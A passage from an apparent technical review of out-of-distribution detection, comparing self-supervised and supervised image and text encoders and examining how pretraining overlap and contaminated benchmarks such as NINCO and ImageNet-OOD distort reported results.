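Some published methods also use novel examples to choose their settings. Ren and colleagues tuned the share of letters to replace on a separate set of novel inputs, although they report that simulated ones can also work. Barkley and colleagues chose ReSCOPED's noise level by testing how well it separated SVHN from CelebA, two datasets that also appear in their main results. They found that a wide range of noise levels worked about equally well, so choosing the level this way probably had little effect on their figures. A developer without novel examples can still set the false-alarm rate, but estimating the share of novel inputs that go undetected requires further information, such as unlabelled data from deployment.

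## Do self-supervised representations detect novel inputs better than supervised ones?

Unlike an ordinary image classifier, the DINOv3 encoders that gave Barkley and colleagues such high AUROCs were trained without labels. They were also trained on far more images, and some are larger networks. Any of these differences could explain the high AUROCs. Testing whether removing the labels helps by itself requires keeping the images and the network the same and changing only the training task. Several groups did something close to this between 2019 and 2021, using datasets small enough to train every network from scratch.

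### Rotation prediction, with and without labels

Hendrycks and colleagues first tried rotation prediction alongside labels. They trained one network to classify CIFAR-10 images, and another to classify them and also predict how far a program had rotated each one. Both networks trained only on CIFAR-10 images. For the first network, the researchers scored novelty using the maximum softmax probability. For the second, they added the rotation loss to a similar measure of confidence, so an image scored as more novel if the network predicted its rotation poorly.

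Across eight kinds of novel input, the average AUROC rose from 0.914 to 0.962. The gain was largest for textures (0.879 to 0.974) and smaller for CIFAR-100 (0.872 to 0.909), which was the hardest to detect. So this experiment only modestly supports the idea that self-supervision helps most with near-OOD images.

The paper's boldest claim, that self-supervision can beat full supervision on such images, comes from a different experiment. The researchers trained a separate network on each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and treated the other nine as novel. A network trained only on horses, for example, learned to predict how far an image had been turned and whether it had been shifted up, down or sideways. Each image's score was the total probability the network gave to the correct answers, and a low score suggested a novel image. The self-supervised networks reached an average AUROC of 0.901, compared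 with 0.873 for the supervised network.

"Supervised" has an unusual meaning here, though. A network with only one class has nothing to classify, so the researchers trained the supervised network to separate that class from a large collection of outside images. It therefore had more data than the self-supervised one, but still did worse on eight of the ten classes. It did better on frogs and on aeroplanes (0.876 against 0.775), the latter perhaps because an aeroplane in the sky can plausibly point in many directions. The result shows that rotation prediction can beat outlier exposure when there is one known class, but not that it beats a classifier trained on ten.

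The gap was much wider on 30 ImageNet classes, where the self-supervised method scored 0.857 and the supervised one 0.561. But rotation prediction alone scored only 0.653. Adding self-attention layers, which help a network compare distant parts of an image, raised this to 0.816. The paper does not report a supervised network with the same layers, so part of the gap may come from the architecture.

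The choice of self-supervised task also mattered a great deal. On CIFAR-10, Deep InfoMax, which trains features to share as much information as possible with the image, averaged 0.579, slightly below the 0.588 from an old statistical method applied directly to the pixels. Another method, which trained the network to cluster images while ignoring changes such as rotation, averaged 0.674. None of these methods used labels, so the absence of labels can't explain why rotation prediction worked.

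Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, tested labelled outside data. They pretrained a network to classify small versions of ImageNet's images, then fine-tuned the whole network on the target dataset. They report that this improved the detection of novel inputs, but on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the average AUROC rose only from 0.718 to 0.739. Neither paper tested what Dietterich later proposed, because the first used self-supervision only on the task's own images and the second used outside images with labels.

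### Using rotated images as examples of novelty

*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) built on SimCLR, again using only the task's own images. Earlier work had found that including rotation among SimCLR's alterations could make the features worse for classification. *CSI* instead treated a rotated photograph as a different image, which the network had to push away from the original. This provided slightly wrong images to train on without collecting more data. *CSI* also trained the network to predict the rotation.

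The basic score multiplies the cosine similarity between an image's features and those of the closest training image by the norm (length) of the image's feature vector. Both quantities tend to be higher for familiar images. The full method averages this score over rotated and randomly altered copies of the image and adds a score from the rotation predictor.

With one CIFAR-10 class as known and the other nine as novel, plain SimCLR averaged 0.879. Training it to ignore rotation reduced the average to 0.765. The full method averaged 0.943. On the 30 ImageNet classes, the full method reached 0.916, compared with 0.857 for the method of Hendrycks and colleagues.

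The same rotations can therefore help or harm detection, depending on whether training teaches the network to notice or ignore them. Classification accuracy would not have revealed this, because after training on all of CIFAR-10 without labels, a linear classifier reached 90.5% on SimCLR's features and 90.2% on CSI's. The right alteration also depends on the images. For photographs of textures, which have no usual way up, treating rotated copies as different gave worse detection than plain SimCLR, while treating noisy copies as different gave better detection.

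Tack and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on all 30 ImageNet classes together, with and without labels. The table shows the AUROC for eight sets of novel images. The last column gives the results of training with both labels and the rotated copies.

| Novel images | CSI without labels | Ordinary classifier | CSI with labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 0.905 | 0.880 | 0.946 |
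| Dogs | 0.971 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| Pets | 0.852 | 0.950 | 0.974 |
| Flowers | 0.947 | 0.897 | 0.962 |
| Food | 0.892 | 0.798 | 0.889 |
| Places | 0.783 | 0.905 | 0.940 |
| Assorted objects | 0.871 | 0.906 | 0.932 |
| Textures | 0.969 | 0.901 | 0.974 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

CSI without labels did better than the ordinary classifier on five sets and worse on three, and the averages are practically equal. This is a good result for a method that had no labels, but the two columns use different scores. The classifier was scored only by its maximum softmax probability, computed once for each image, and a better score might have put it ahead.

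Tack and colleagues also found that improper resizing had left artefacts in two popular test sets, which made the images easy to detect whatever they showed. When the researchers resized one of the sets properly, the AUROC of a rotation-prediction method fell from 0.892 to 0.777, and that of CSI from 0.975 to 0.903. Some of the high scores in earlier papers were probably due to these artefacts.

### The same network and score, with and without labels

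The cleanest early comparison is in *SSD*, which trained the same kind of network on the same images for the same number of steps, once with SimCLR's contrastive loss and once with labels. It then applied a Mahalanobis score to both sets of features. In its main table of 23 pairs of known and novel datasets, the network trained without labels did better on 15, tied on 3 and did worse on 5. The paper's text gives a lower figure, 56% of 16 pairs. These six pairs show how much the results varied.

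| Known images | Novel images | Without labels | With labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.696 | 0.553 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 0.829 | 0.988 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.948 | 0.840 |
| ImageNet | Textures | 0.954 | 0.851 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.452 | 0.755 |

The last row, where the detector without labels did worse than guessing, matters most for real use. ImageNet is by far the largest of the four known datasets, and ImageNet-O is a set of hard novel images whose low-level statistics resemble ImageNet's.

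However, the features were only part of the problem. The researchers also tested a version of the score that uses a few examples of the novel images, and one example from each novel class raised the AUROC on ImageNet-O from 0.452 to 0.894. The encoder trained without labels had evidently represented much of the difference between familiar and novel images, but the ordinary Mahalanobis score did not detect it. With their oracle, Li and colleagues found the same kind of gap in other encoders.

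Using the same score for both networks can put one of them at a disadvantage. In the second row, the labelled network gets only 0.553 with the Mahalanobis score. An ordinary classifier scored by maximum softmax probability gets 0.780 on the same pair, which is higher than the unlabelled network's 0.696. The apparent win for self-supervision in that row is therefore due more to the Mahalanobis score being a poor fit for the labelled features than to what those features contain.

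For this pair, rotation prediction without labels scored 0.501, no better than guessing, so contrastive learning was clearly the better self-supervised task here. Adding labels to the contrastive loss, by treating all images of one class as copies of each other, raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.906 to 0.934.

One experiment added 10,000 of STL-10's unlabelled images to its 5,000 labelled training images, which raised the AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 0.947 to 0.994. This suggests that training on more unlabelled data may help. But 5,000 images are very few for estimating how thousands of features vary together, so if the researchers also used the extra images to fit the novelty score, some of the gain may have come from that better fit.

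### Changing how novel the input is

A fixed test set has only one level of difficulty. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance of Self-Supervised Learning*, Park, Jo and colleagues (2020) built tests with adjustable difficulty. In the simplest, the known inputs were points on a plane belonging to two classes, and the novel points lay on a circle whose radius was 1 to 5.9 times that of the known points.

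One study compared networks that only learned to classify with networks that also learned the SimCLR or BYOL task. With a distance-based training loss and a Mahalanobis score, all the networks did equally well on the most distant (far-OOD) inputs. Self-supervision helped only as the novel inputs got closer to the training data.

For images, they blended each CIFAR photograph with one from another dataset and varied the share of each. With self-supervision, which again used only the task's own images, the detectors responded to a smaller share of the novel image. The benefit was small with the maximum softmax probability score, but much larger with the Mahalanobis score when the network had also learned BYOL's task.

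That network was also a slightly better classifier, with 78.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 against 76.2% for the one trained only on labels. Vaze and colleagues' correlation between accuracy and detection suggests that some of the improvement in detection may have come from better classification. It is also unclear whether testing a network on a faint house number laid over a photograph of a horse shows much about how well it would detect an unfamiliar animal. Park and colleagues themselves call it debatable whether the blending ratio measures distance from the known data.

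Their text experiment did use outside data. They took a language model pretrained to fill in missing words and fine-tuned it to tell English documents from French ones, then replaced some of the sentences in the test documents with Vietnamese. The pretrained model's AUROC rose steadily as the share of Vietnamese grew. The AUROC of a network without pretraining was erratic, and over part of the range it fell as the share grew. Because the pretrained model had also trained on a large amount of extra text, the comparison can't separate the effect of the pretraining task from the effect of the data.

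In these small experiments, adding a self-supervised task to training with labels almost always helped, while replacing the labels with a self-supervised task gave mixed results. Yang and colleagues replaced the labels in their tests on facial expressions, and the classifier trained with labels did much better.

### Large encoders without labels

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argued that large pretrained transformers need supervised fine-tuning of the whole network to detect near-OOD images well. Their Mahalanobis score also needed labels because it was class-conditional.

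Barkley and colleagues tested whether newer encoders still need either of these. They kept each encoder frozen and fitted their scores to unlabelled images. ReSCOPED, applied to features from the large DINOv3 model, reached an AUROC of 0.943 with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data. They say this closely matches the fine-tuned models.

They also ran a harder test, with 200 ImageNet classes as the known data. The novel images came from SSB-hard and NINCO, two datasets whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's.

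| DINOv3 model | SSB-hard, label-free Mahalanobis | SSB-hard, ReSCOPED | NINCO, label-free Mahalanobis | NINCO, ReSCOPED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0.714 | 0.617 | 0.700 | 0.612 |
| Base | 0.795 | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.838 |
| Large | 0.865 | 0.855 | 0.908 | 0.910 |

All three models come from the same collection of 1.689 billion images, so the improvement from top to bottom is mainly due to model size. The choice of score also mattered less as the models grew. Averaged over the two sets, the gap between the scores fell from 0.093 for the small model to 0.005 for the large one. But with CIFAR-10 as the known data, the Mahalanobis AUROC for house numbers fell from 0.997 for the small model to 0.983 for the large one, though there was hardly any room for improvement.

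Even at the best of these AUROCs, 0.865, the model scores the familiar image as more novel in about one in seven random pairs of a novel and a familiar image. DINOv3's pretraining images may also have included many of the "novel" classes.

For text, Barkley and colleagues averaged the features of all the tokens in each input and applied the same scores. They tested this on CLINC150, which contains requests to a digital assistant in 150 categories, along with requests that fit none of them. The label-free Mahalanobis AUROC rose with the size of the Qwen3 language model, from 0.856 with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.867 with 1.7 billion and 0.903 with 4 billion, the largest they tested. With BERT, a much older and smaller model, it was 0.791.

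The pattern was different when the known data were film reviews and the novel data came from other kinds of text. BERT scored 0.965, and the largest Qwen3 model scored 0.951. After other researchers adapted BERT to the reviews without using their class labels, it scored 0.981. Size evidently matters less when the novel text differs from the known text in obvious ways. None of these language models was trained from the start on labels, so the results can't show whether self-supervision is better for text.

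### When encoders trained with labels win

We need large encoders trained with labels to see what labels contribute at this scale. Janiak and colleagues tested many, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known data. With the class-conditional Mahalanobis score, the share of novel images wrongly accepted (FPR@95) ranged from 25% to 57% across encoders. The table gives the average over five sets of novel images for some of the encoders. ImageNet-21k is a larger labelled collection with about 21,000 classes.

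| Encoder | Size | Training | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT | Base | ImageNet labels | 45.7% | 44.9% |
| DeiT3 | Base | ImageNet labels, improved method | 43.3% | 40.8% |
| MAE | Base | Masked prediction, then ImageNet labels | 43.5% | 41.7% |
| ViT | Small | ImageNet-21k labels, then ImageNet labels | 51.0% | 44.9% |
| ViT | Base | ImageNet-21k labels, then ImageNet labels | 35.7% | 37.6% |
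| ViT | Large | ImageNet-21k labels, then ImageNet labels | 25.3% | 26.9% |
| DINOv2 | Base | 142 million images, no labels | 33.8% | 41.4% |

The first three rows come closest to isolating the effect of the training task, since the networks are the same size and learned from the same collection of images. MAE, a masked autoencoder, did about two or three percentage points better than the plain ViT, but DeiT3 did just as well using only labels and a better training method. In this test, any benefit from self-supervised pretraining on the same images was therefore no larger than the benefit from improving supervised training.

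More data had a much larger effect. With the Mahalanobis score, first training the base-sized ViT on ImageNet-21k reduced the share of novel images accepted from 45.7% to 35.7%. Model size mattered even more. With the same two stages of training, that share was 51.0% for the small ViT, 35.7% for the base one and 25.3% for the large one. Encoders trained with labels also improve with scale, so the gains in Barkley and colleagues' table are not evidence for self-supervision in particular.

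DINOv2 and the base-sized ViT trained on ImageNet-21k are the same size, and which one detects novel inputs better depends on the score. DINOv2 is slightly ahead with the Mahalanobis score and behind with the relative version. DINOv2 should benefit from training on many more images, and the ViT from training on the labels that define the known classes in this test. The large ViT beats DINOv2 with both scores, but it is a larger network. Janiak and colleagues give no detection results for DINOv3, so we can't tell whether it would have matched the large ViT.

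Barkley and colleagues' appendix reports results for four base-sized encoders (a ViT classifier and three successive generations of DINO) on four small datasets that none of them had learned to classify. The classifier's label-free Mahalanobis AUROC, averaged over the nine pairs of known and novel datasets, was 0.978. This was higher than the original DINO's 0.961 and DINOv2's 0.975, but lower than DINOv3's 0.990.

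It did worst on the near-OOD pair, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, scoring 0.869. The three DINO encoders scored 0.895, 0.952 and 0.923, in order of age. This is some of the better evidence that self-supervised features help with near-OOD images when the encoder has had no labels for the task. But the encoders also learned from different images, and one pair of small datasets is limited evidence.

Janiak and colleagues' results also complicate the argument for fine-tuning, because most of its benefit disappeared with a different scoring formula. A base-sized ViT trained only on ImageNet-21k accepted 53.2% of novel images with the Mahalanobis score, and fine-tuning on ImageNet cut this to 35.7%. With the relative score, the same fine-tuning only reduced the rate from 39.8% to 37.6%. The encoder had already trained on labels before fine-tuning, so the result concerns the final fine-tuning stage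 and not labels in general.

Accuracy was a poor predictor of detection across these models, unlike in the smaller experiments of Vaze and colleagues, so a developer can't rely on it to choose an encoder for detecting novel inputs. The base-sized ViT trained on both collections classified 78.5% of ImageNet images correctly and accepted 35.7% of novel ones. BEiTv2, another pretrained encoder, reached 85.5% accuracy but accepted 40.2% of novel images.

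### Predicting which encoder will work

Janiak and colleagues looked for a property of the known images' features that would explain these differences. The most useful was the product of two numbers, m and |s|. A lower product was associated with better detection for every version of the Mahalanobis score they tested.

The first number, m, is the local intrinsic dimension. It estimates how many independent directions the features vary in around a typical image. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances from an image to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, then:

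m = −1 / [ (1/k) Σⱼ log(rⱼ/rₖ) ]

The researchers used 50 neighbours and averaged the result over the dataset. The formula works because more of the neighbours lie near the outer edge as the number of dimensions grows. If points are spread evenly, about half the neighbours lie beyond 71% of the distance to the furthest one in two dimensions, and beyond 97% in 20 dimensions. With 20 dimensions, the logarithms are therefore close to zero, which makes m large.

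The second number describes how the variation within each class is divided between directions. The researchers computed the variance λᵢ along each direction, sorted the variances from largest to smallest, and fitted a straight line to their logarithms:

log λᵢ ≈ a + s·i

A large |s| means the variance falls quickly from one direction to the next. For an encoder with 768 features, the first variance would be about 46 times the last with a slope of −0.005, and about 2,100 times the last with a slope of −0.01.

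This matters because the Mahalanobis score divides by the variance. We can write the score as the squared distance from the class mean multiplied by a "stretch" factor:

W = Σᵢ pᵢ/λᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the squared distance that lies along direction i. With the variances of 4 and 0.25 from the earlier Mahalanobis example, an ordinary image has a stretch of 1/4 if it differs from the mean only along the first direction, and 4 if it differs only along the second. At the same distance from the mean, the second image gets a score 16 times as high. When ordinary scores vary this much, the threshold has to be high to accept 95% of ordinary images, so more novel images fall below it.

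The two numbers can compensate for each other. An encoder can work well with features that vary in many local directions if the variances are fairly even, or with a steep drop in variance if the features vary in only a few directions locally. Randomly rotating the differences from the mean confirmed part of this explanation. The rotation left all the distances unchanged but considerably altered how much the stretch varied between images.

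A developer could use m·|s| to choose between encoders without any novel images, but would need labels to find the variance within classes. The evidence for the rule is a correlation across a couple of dozen encoders, all tested with ImageNet as the known data. A related formula is meant to predict how much ordinary scores vary within one encoder as its features are rescaled. Its predictions had a median rank correlation of only about 0.54 with the true values, and it worked much better for some encoders than for others.

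The rule does not depend on whether an encoder was trained with labels. Janiak and colleagues compared the variances directly and found that encoders pretrained on larger, more varied datasets kept more variation within each class. Fine-tuning on labels then tended to move the classes further apart while preserving that variation.

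## What happens when the "novel" input was already in the pretraining data?

An input can be new to the task, because the labelled set has no label for it, or new to the model, because nothing like it appeared in any of the training data. For a network trained from scratch on the labelled set, an input that is new to the task is usually new to the model too. With pretraining, an input can be new only to the task. For example, the pretraining data may include tuk-tuks even if the labelled set doesn't, while a rare stream insect may be missing from both.

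For a developer who follows Dietterich's advice, this earlier exposure is the goal. But good results on objects seen in pretraining are weak evidence that the encoder will do well on objects nobody had photographed when it was trained.

### Familiar to the encoder, missing from the labels

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* that earlier exposure to a kind of object can make it harder to flag as novel. They took encoders pretrained on ImageNet, with or without its labels, and trained only a new final layer on CIFAR-10 (linear probing). The novel inputs were photos from up to 30 ImageNet classes that don't overlap with CIFAR-10. These photos came from ImageNet's test and validation images, so the encoders had trained on other photos of the same classes.

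The table gives the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability for four ResNet-50 encoders. SwAV, like BYOL, uses no explicit negatives, and MoCo v2 is contrastive. The last two columns use photos whose classes are not among ImageNet's labels.

| Pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photos | iNaturalist | SUN (scenes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet labels | 90.7% | 0.958 | 0.873 | 0.899 |
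| BYOL | 92.2% | 0.860 | 0.836 | 0.884 |
| SwAV | 91.9% | 0.811 | 0.875 | 0.887 |
| MoCo v2 | 90.4% | 0.694 | 0.738 | 0.787 |

The four classifiers were about equally accurate, but those whose encoders were trained without labels were much worse at flagging ImageNet photos as novel. The pattern was the same for small transformers, where the encoder trained on labels scored 0.982 and DINO scored 0.800. When CIFAR-100 was the known data, MoCo v2 scored 0.492, no better than guessing.

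Miyai and colleagues explain this by where the novel images fall in the feature space. The final layer divides that space into regions, one for each known class, and the model's confidence is high deep inside a region. Training on labels pulls photos of acorns, for example, into one tight cluster, which will probably lie away from the middle of any CIFAR-10 region. Self-supervised training doesn't use labels, so the acorn features are more scattered, and some fall deep inside the region for "frog" or "bird".

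The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, since the paper illustrates the scattering with a drawing and doesn't measure it. The researchers also argue that the pretraining is at fault, not the score, because most newer scores showed the same gap. But one newer score, DICE, which ignores the less important weights in the final layer, raised SwAV's AUROC from 0.811 to 0.986. So at least for SwAV, much of the problem was in how the score used the features.

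The comparison also favours the labelled encoder, because it had trained on labels for the classes that were treated as novel in the test. A developer can't count on that advantage. In the last two columns, where ImageNet's labels didn't cover the novel classes, SwAV was level with the labelled encoder on one set and only slightly behind on the other. MoCo v2 was still clearly worse. Most of the labelled encoder's lead over SwAV therefore seems to come from having trained on labels for the novel classes.

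CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, did even worse than MoCo v2. With a linear classifier on CLIP's features, the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from the ImageNet photos was 0.611. Miyai and colleagues treat almost any natural photo as potentially familiar to an encoder trained on this much web data.

### Measuring distance instead of confidence

Known images fill only a small part of each region, so a photo can lie deep inside the "frog" region and still be far from the features of every actual frog. Miyai and colleagues therefore used nearest-neighbour distance on the frozen encoder's features instead of the classifier. The table compares the two scores for the two weakest encoders.

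| Known images | Novel images | SwAV, softmax | SwAV, distance | MoCo v2, softmax | MoCo v2, distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photos | 0.811 | 1.000 | 0.694 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet photos | 0.717 | 1.000 | 0.492 | 1.000 |
| Food-101 | ImageNet photos | 0.831 | 0.999 | 0.687 | 0.998 |
| Caltech-101 | ImageNet photos | 0.921 | 0.962 | 0.854 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.850 | 0.805 | 0.848 | 0.770 |

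The perfect scores in the first two rows are suspicious. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and the researchers enlarged them to 224, which made them blurry next to the sharp ImageNet photos. A distance score could separate the two by sharpness alone. In the last row, where both sets are equally blurry, the distance score did worse than the softmax score. Caltech-101 and Food-101 are fairer tests because they contain ordinary photos. The distance score still helped a lot on both, although telling food from other objects is fairly easy.

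These results are compatible with the high scores that frozen encoders reached in the previous section. The failures came from scores based on a classifier's confidence, while Barkley and colleagues measured how unusual the features were. They also shrank every image in their small-image tests to 32 pixels before enlarging it, so differences in sharpness can't explain their AUROC of 0.970 for the large DINOv3 model on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. That is far above the 0.77 to 0.84 that distance scores achieved on the same pair with Miyai and colleagues' four encoders, so measuring the features directly is evidently not enough if the features are weak.

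A developer who doesn't know which kind of novelty to expect could combine the two approaches. ViM, a score that uses both features and logits, reached about 0.90 on CIFAR-100 and 1.000 on the ImageNet photos with all four encoders.

Fine-tuning the whole network also closed most of the gap. With the softmax score, MoCo v2 rose from 0.694 to 0.930 on the ImageNet photos, and the labelled encoder from 0.958 to 0.971. Miyai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the networks forget what they had learned about the novel classes. Fine-tuning may equally have helped by making the features within each known class more similar, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

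### Known objects in "novel" test sets

The opposite kind of overlap, where a supposedly novel image contains an object from a known class, also distorts results. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the main test sets used with ImageNet. In this list, the percentage is the share that contained an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

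- Places: 59.5%
- Species: 57.0%
- SSB-hard: 41.6%
- Textures: 25.6%
- ImageNet-O: 20.2%
- OpenImage-O: 4.9%
- iNaturalist plants: 2.5%

Sometimes the labels overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, a picture of something novel also contains a known object. One photo of a flying fox, a novel animal, has oranges in the background. A strong classifier recognised the oranges, and the benchmark counted its confidence as an error. A weaker one missed them and predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the benchmark counted as correctly detecting a novel image.

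Removing the contaminated images from the Species sample reduced the FPR@95 by 25.6 percentage points for the softmax score and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score, so contamination had made the Mahalanobis score's lead look smaller than it was. Contamination may also be one reason the large DINOv3 model did worse on SSB-hard than on a cleaner set. However, Barkley and colleagues used only 200 of the 1,000 classes as known, so fewer images would have contained a known class.

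A detector can look better than a perfect one on such data. A perfect detector would accept about 95% of the images with known objects. Those accepted images would make up 57% of Places, and the benchmark would count them all as errors. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) report in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that EVA02, a strong ImageNet classifier, accepted only 25% of Places with its best score, so it must have rejected more than half of the images with known objects.

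Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). They chose 64 classes from existing datasets and websites and checked each class against dictionary definitions and biological classifications. They looked at every image themselves, with a classifier's five best guesses displayed to remind them of the 1,000 known classes, and removed any doubtful images. This left 5,879 images.

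### Removing the change of source

NINCO's images come from different sources than ImageNet's, so a detector might still flag them by style. *ImageNet-OOD* avoids this by taking its novel classes from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet's 1,000 classes come. It excludes those 1,000 classes and any category broader or narrower than one of them. It also excludes all living things, because the category tree is unreliable there (it doesn't place cattle under "herbivore", for instance). The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes, and took 20 hours of choosing classes by hand and 6 hours of checking images.

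Most of the progress in detecting novel inputs disappeared on the researchers' own dataset. They tested nine detection scores on 13 networks trained on ImageNet's labels. The best score beat the maximum softmax probability by 5.5 percentage points of AUROC on OpenImage-O, but no score beat it by as much as one point on their own dataset.

The newer scores responded more to covariate shift. The researchers compared novel objects with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other forms, such as drawings and toys, and matched the two sets for distance from ImageNet. Three newer scores still flagged the ImageNet-R images more readily than the novel objects. In one example, zooming in on a photo of an ostrich left the classifier correct and 98% confident. However, the ViM score rated the original photo as more familiar than 99% of the novel images, and the zoomed one as more familiar than only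 62%.

The researchers also ran the scores on networks with random weights. An untrained network has seen no data, so every AUROC should be about 0.5. The scores still rated blurred photos as novel and noisy ones as familiar. On the new test set, the AUROCs stayed near 0.5, which suggests that simple image statistics don't distinguish its novel classes from the familiar ones. Running an untrained network takes little compute and would be a useful check for other benchmarks too.

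This is a problem for the distance remedy. When the known images were sketches, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.263, so it scored a sketch of a known object as more novel than a photo of a novel object about three times out of four. The softmax score had an AUROC of 0.464, also below chance. The study didn't test detectors built on self-supervised encoders, which might behave differently.

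Matching the source makes overlap with the pretraining data worse, because any encoder pretrained on ImageNet-21k has already trained on these novel classes with their labels. DINOv2's training set probably included many of them too.

Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for novel images in ImageNet's validation set. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 images and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of these using a language model's description and a reverse image search, and a third joined when they disagreed. They found an object from ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 962 images and couldn't settle 980. The remaining 655 showed something outside those classes, such as a Denison barb (a striped fish) that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

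These images are very hard to flag. With the best of 21 scores, EVA02 accepted 65.0% of them, compared with 16.9% of NINCO and 18.8% of the Princeton set. The best supervised classifier, a linear one on the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3, accepted 64.4%. The Princeton set also comes from ImageNet's own collection process, so sharing a source with ImageNet can't explain most of the gap between the Princeton set and these images. A more likely reason is that people had already mistaken these images for known classes. They are close to a worst case, not a typical sample of novel inputs.

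### Recognised but not flagged

Some of these failures involve objects that the encoder represents well. One of NINCO's hardest classes is the Galápagos fur seal, which resembles ImageNet's sea lions. Using the Mahalanobis score, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k accepted 98% of the fur seal photos as known. Yet a classifier of the same type that used the ImageNet-21k labels, which include "fur seal", identified the animal correctly in 92% of the photos.

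Rozumnyi and colleagues measured this gap directly with eight models that, like CLIP, compare images with text. A developer gives such a model the names of the known classes and can add a list of other names as well. The score is the share of the total similarity that falls on the known names:

s(x) = K / (K + N)

K sums exp(similarity/0.01) over the known names, and N does the same for the other names. Suppose a photo of a Denison barb has a similarity of 0.30 to the known name "electric ray", 0.33 to "Denison barb", and much less to every other name. If the list of other names leaves out "Denison barb", the score is close to 1 and the detector classifies the fish as known. If the list includes it, N is about 20 times K, the score drops to about 0.05, and the detector flags the fish as novel.

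The share of the 655 images wrongly accepted, averaged over the eight models, depended heavily on this list:

| Other names given to the model | Novel images accepted |
| --- | --- |
| None (best ordinary score) | 77.8% |
| Words from a general dictionary | 74.6% |
| Near relatives of each known class, from a language model | 58.6% |
| The true names of the novel objects | 13.8% |

No real detector could use the last list, since it contains the answers, but the result shows that the features already separate most of these objects from the known classes. The developer lacks a way to ask about the right alternatives. Because these models trained on captions, the result may not carry over fully to encoders trained on images alone, though Li and colleagues found a similar gap when they used their oracle with DINOv2.

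A remaining question is how much of pretraining's benefit depends on having trained on the novel class itself. Bitterwolf and colleagues split NINCO's classes by whether they fall under an ImageNet-21k label, then compared networks with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. The table shows the share of novel images accepted with the Mahalanobis score.

| Network | Class not in ImageNet-21k: no pretraining | Pretrained | Class in ImageNet-21k: no pretraining | Pretrained |
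| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT | 56.6% | 31.7% | 60.6% | 26.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 59.3% | 31.0% | 66.8% | 52.6% |
| Swin | 58.9% | 40.1% | 64.7% | 66.5% |

Pretraining improved all three networks by 19 to 28 percentage points on classes it hadn't covered. On classes it had covered, the effect ranged from a large improvement to a slight decline. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on having trained on the objects being recognised. However, the two groups of classes differ in difficulty and size, with only 9 classes in one and 55 in the other, and this pretraining used labels, unlike self-supervised learning.

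### Inputs newer than the training data

The most direct way to rule out earlier exposure is to test on things that didn't exist when the developers collected the pretraining data, such as a new type of vehicle. This requires a known cut-off date and new photos of old things, because cameras and editing styles change and a detector could otherwise respond to the date of the photo. Somebody would also have to check every image for known objects, as was done for NINCO. The test would no longer rule out earlier exposure for the next generation of encoders, which would train on photos of the new vehicle.

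In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) partly address this problem with a benchmark that defines novelty separately for each model. They collected images for 560 concepts, including 80 "time-lagged" ones that are affected by change over time, and tested 37 models that compare images with text. A model recognises a concept if the similarity between the image and the concept's name exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that only about 5% of ordinary background images would match any of the names.

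On the harder half of the benchmark, average recognition was 51.4% for models released in 2024 and 52.4% for those released in 2025. Only the time-lagged and fictional concepts improved on both the full benchmark and the harder half, while the other five categories got worse. We would expect this pattern if the newer models had simply trained on newer data. But the 2024 figure comes from three versions of a single model, DFN-CLIP, and the 2025 figure matches the average for another model, SigLIP2, so other differences between the two models could explain the pattern.

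Nothing ensures that a concept in the benchmark is newer than a given model's training data, and image generators produced about half of the pictures, so it isn't a strict test of inputs from after the cut-off. It also measures recognition, not whether a detector would flag an input as new. Luo and colleagues did test detection, using pet breeds as the known classes. The AUROC was 0.830 on the full benchmark and 0.831 on the harder part, even though all 37 models recognised fewer concepts there. In this test, whether a concept was new to the model made almost no difference to whether the detector flagged it as new to the task.

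Web-scale training sets probably already contain the blur and noise used in older tests of covariate shift, but researchers can create novel inputs by inventing new ways to alter an image. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six new types of distortion that these training sets were unlikely to include, and measured whether models could still name the object.

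## Does pretraining keep a model accurate on unfamiliar inputs?

The second benefit researchers hope to get from pretraining is a model that stays accurate on unfamiliar inputs. If a model can still name the object in a distorted photo, there is little need to flag the photo as unusual. This benefit applies only to covariate shift, and good detection scores don't show that a model has it. High accuracy on shifted images doesn't show that pretraining made the model robust either, because models that are more accurate on ordinary images are usually more accurate on shifted ones too. A pretrained model may do well on both just because it is a better classifier.

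### Accuracy on the line

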